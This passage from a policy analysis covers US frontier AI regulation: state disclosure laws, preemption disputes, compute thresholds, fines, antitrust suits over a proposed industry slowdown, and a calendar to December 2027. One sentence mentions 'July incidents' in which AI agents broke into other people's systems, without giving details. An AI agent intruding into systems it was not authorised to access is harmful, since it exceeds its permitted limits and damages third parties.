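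California's experience suggests that disclosure rules cause little delay. In the eleven months its law has been in force, American developers have released new frontier models every few weeks. Federal officials acting without a specific law caused the summer's best-known delays, to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. California's experience does not show how much delay audits every six months would cause, since no state has yet tried them.

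The industry's strongest complaint is that state rules conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel in December that these conflicts are especially expensive for small businesses. That argument is reasonable for the 131 state AI laws, on all subjects, that CCIA counted in 2025, but much weaker for frontier safety, because New York's law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A larger company can meet all three states' reporting deadlines by following New York's.

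CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is poor evidence about the cost of rules for a handful of frontier developers.

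Rules in this field age quickly, but compute thresholds age faster than reporting duties. As training runs grow, a threshold of 10^26 operations will cover more ordinary products, while a smaller model made by distillation could be dangerous and still fall below it. A duty to report when an agent breaks into someone else's system would have covered the July incidents whatever methods the agents used. Congress could therefore write the lasting duties into law and let CAISI update the thresholds and tests.

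Both sides use the speed of change to support their case. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was objecting to a three-year freeze on state rules because it would keep states from responding to new risks. An outdated federal law would do more harm if it also prevented states from fixing the problem.

The penalties in the present laws are weak. New York's $1 million fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The daily fines in the June draft could have reached $365 million a year for a single continuing violation, enough to matter even to the largest developers. A legal duty with a trivial fine works mostly through publicity, much as a voluntary commitment does, although it also gives officials a right to the information.

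### The antitrust suits

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal risk. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to pace the release of new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

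American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers must first prove that there was an agreement, which is difficult because executives can reach the same opinion separately and say so in public. They must also show harm, such as higher prices or worse products, but the companies kept releasing stronger models through the autumn.

If the companies agreed to slow down, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, and that private groups could not decide competition was too dangerous in their industry.

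The Accord adds to the antitrust risk because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, as Crowell & Moring pointed out in October. Companies can agree fairly safely on how to test a model, but not on when to release one. White House encouragement does not by itself make an agreement lawful. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

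Binding law would avoid much of this problem. If Congress required every developer to pause training when a model failed a certain test, companies that paused would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with their competitors. The suits therefore strengthen the case for legislation, even if the subscribers lose.

### Calendar to December 2027

In this table, "in force" means a rule already applies, and "scheduled" means a law, an agency or the companies have set a date. "Proposed" items still need a vote, and "forecast" items are predictions.

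| Date | Event | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since January 2026 | California's SB 53 | In force |
| Since August 2026 | European Commission can enforce its rules on the most capable models | In force |
| Since 19 November 2026 | US licence rule for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely | In force |
| 11 December 2026 | Temporary funding for the US government runs out | Scheduled |
| By 3 January 2027 | Congress votes on the 2027 defence bill, including chip controls | Proposed |
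| 31 December 2026 | Accord companies form internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for controls | Scheduled, voluntary |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect | Scheduled |
| 3 January 2027 | New Congress begins, and unpassed bills expire | Scheduled |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close on the chip rule | Scheduled |
| 31 January 2027 | Accord companies have minimum standards, and board committees aim to have met | Scheduled, voluntary |
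| About 1 February 2027 | Super Intelligence Force reports on risks and the federal role | Scheduled |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese customers need a licence | Scheduled |
| 2027, no date | New versions of the FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban | Proposed |
| During 2027 | Open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, according to a British official | Forecast |
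| August 2027 | Older models on the EU market must meet the EU's rules | Scheduled |
| 1 October 2027 | Target date for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command | Scheduled |
| October 2027 | US government and a leading developer form a joint oversight committee, in the scenario *AI 2027* | Forecast |
| December 2027 | Congress finishes the 2028 defence bill, possibly with rules for frontier models | Forecast |
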